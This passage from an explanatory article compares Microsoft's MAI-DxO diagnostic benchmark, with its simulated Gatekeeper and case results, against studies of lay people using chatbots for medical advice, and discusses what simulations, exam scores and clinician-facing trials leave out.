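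In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics. It ordered a brain scan and other tests estimated to cost $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, the system considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something toxic in the hospital, so it asked about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking some, a test confirmed it, and the total came to $795. A patient might well keep quiet about this or never connect it with their symptoms, so the system had to raise the possibility itself.

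EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians worked alone, and the comparison didn't include the specialist teams that would normally handle the hardest cases.

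### What the simulation leaves out

MAI-DxO sent its questions to what Nori and colleagues call the Gatekeeper, a language model with the complete case file, including the diagnosis. It answered specific questions in clinical language and refused to answer vague ones. If the system ordered a test that the original doctors had never done, the Gatekeeper made up a result that fitted the rest of the case, because saying that the result was unavailable would have revealed that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and concluded that none of the eight gave away the diagnosis.

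This is a good way to measure whether a system can choose questions and tests, but it removes most of the difficulties that Bean and colleagues' participants had.

| | MAI-DxO's simulated cases | A person using a chatbot at home |
|---|---|---|
| First description | A summary of a published medical case | Whatever the person thinks to mention |
| Answers to questions | Drawn from a complete case file | Depend on what the person noticed, remembers and understands |
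| Tests | Results for any specific test | Usually none |
| Final decision | Made by the system | Made by the person |
| Patients with nothing serious | None | Common |

One of the simulated cases opens with a 52-year-old man's fever, respiratory failure, chest imaging and a blood result, so someone has already chosen and measured the relevant facts. A person at home might start with only "my head hurts". Even a well-chosen question may then fail, because the person may misunderstand it or, like many of the operators in Ask2Decide, reply without adding the fact that would correct the AI's mistake.

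These cases also include no healthy patients, so a system that found a serious illness in everyone could do well on them but would send many people with colds to hospital. Nori and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't measure how often the system would raise such false alarms.

Bean and colleagues' own simulations suggest that artificial patients can be misleading. They had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the same three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right action 57% of the time, well above the human participants on both measures. The simulations also did not show which scenarios people would find difficult, since a scenario's score with simulated patients was only weakly related to people's choice of action and unrelated to whether they named a relevant condition. The simulated patients also behaved far too uniformly.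 In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten of them chose the right action or none did.

Scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do with a model's help. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

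### Acting out an illness

Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each to act out written medical scenarios. A person with a real headache has more reason to persist, and can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. But participants were given every relevant symptom in plain language, while a real patient has to notice and remember the symptoms, perhaps while in pain or frightened. The acting could therefore have made the results look either worse or better than real life. It is a less convincing explanation for why chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, since both groups acted out the same scenarios.

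In some tests of language models during real medical visits, the clinician uses the model and the patient doesn't. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a randomized trial, with 9,347 visits in its main analysis, in which the model assisted clinical officers, who are trained to diagnose and treat common illnesses but aren't doctors. Clinical officers know which symptoms to ask about and can judge the model's suggestions, so such a trial can't show how patients would manage using a model without a clinician.

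EconoTimes reports that in Microsoft's next study, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will use MAI-DxO themselves, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. Microsoft has not given a start date. The study could show whether the system still asks good questions when the answers come from real people. But the comparison won't show whether patients would understand its advice and act on it, which is the step where Bean and colleagues saw the larger loss.

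### Newer models and more experienced users

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now far behind the best ones. They describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but doubt that higher benchmark scores will necessarily help real users. More medical knowledge could improve the models' 56% score for choosing an action. But they already scored 95% for naming a condition, so most of the gain there would have to come from better questions and clearer explanations.

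MAI-DxO's results show that newer systems can question a reliable source very well, but other evidence suggests that asking is still a relative weakness. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with eight human experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models scored higher than the experts for diagnostic rigor (3.14 against 2.54) and appropriate treatment (3.48 against 2.96), but lower for interviewing (3.72 against 4.25), which reflects how efficiently the interviewer gathers relevant information.

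HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Rao and colleagues found leading models good at giving a final diagnosis but worse at a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. A chatbot needs that list to choose its questions. If the list omits bleeding around the brain, the chatbot is less likely to ask whether a headache came on suddenly.

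People may also get better at using chatbots with practice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial with 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The model helped them a great deal, but medical students have some idea of which symptoms matter and which suggestions make sense, and Bean and colleagues' participants lacked that knowledge. The trial is therefore better evidence that medical training helps than that practice with chatbots does.

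Practice alone may teach people little, because they often don't find out whether the advice was right. If a chatbot tells someone to rest and the headache goes away, the advice will seem good even if the person should have seen a doctor. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people who used GPT-4o named fewer relevant conditions than the control group and chose the right action no more often. Yet afterward they were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes.

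Patients without medical knowledge can ask the chatbot what other information it needs before it gives advice. This question might have led the patients to mention where the gallstone pain was or that the headache started suddenly. They would still have to decide which of the chatbot's suggestions to believe.
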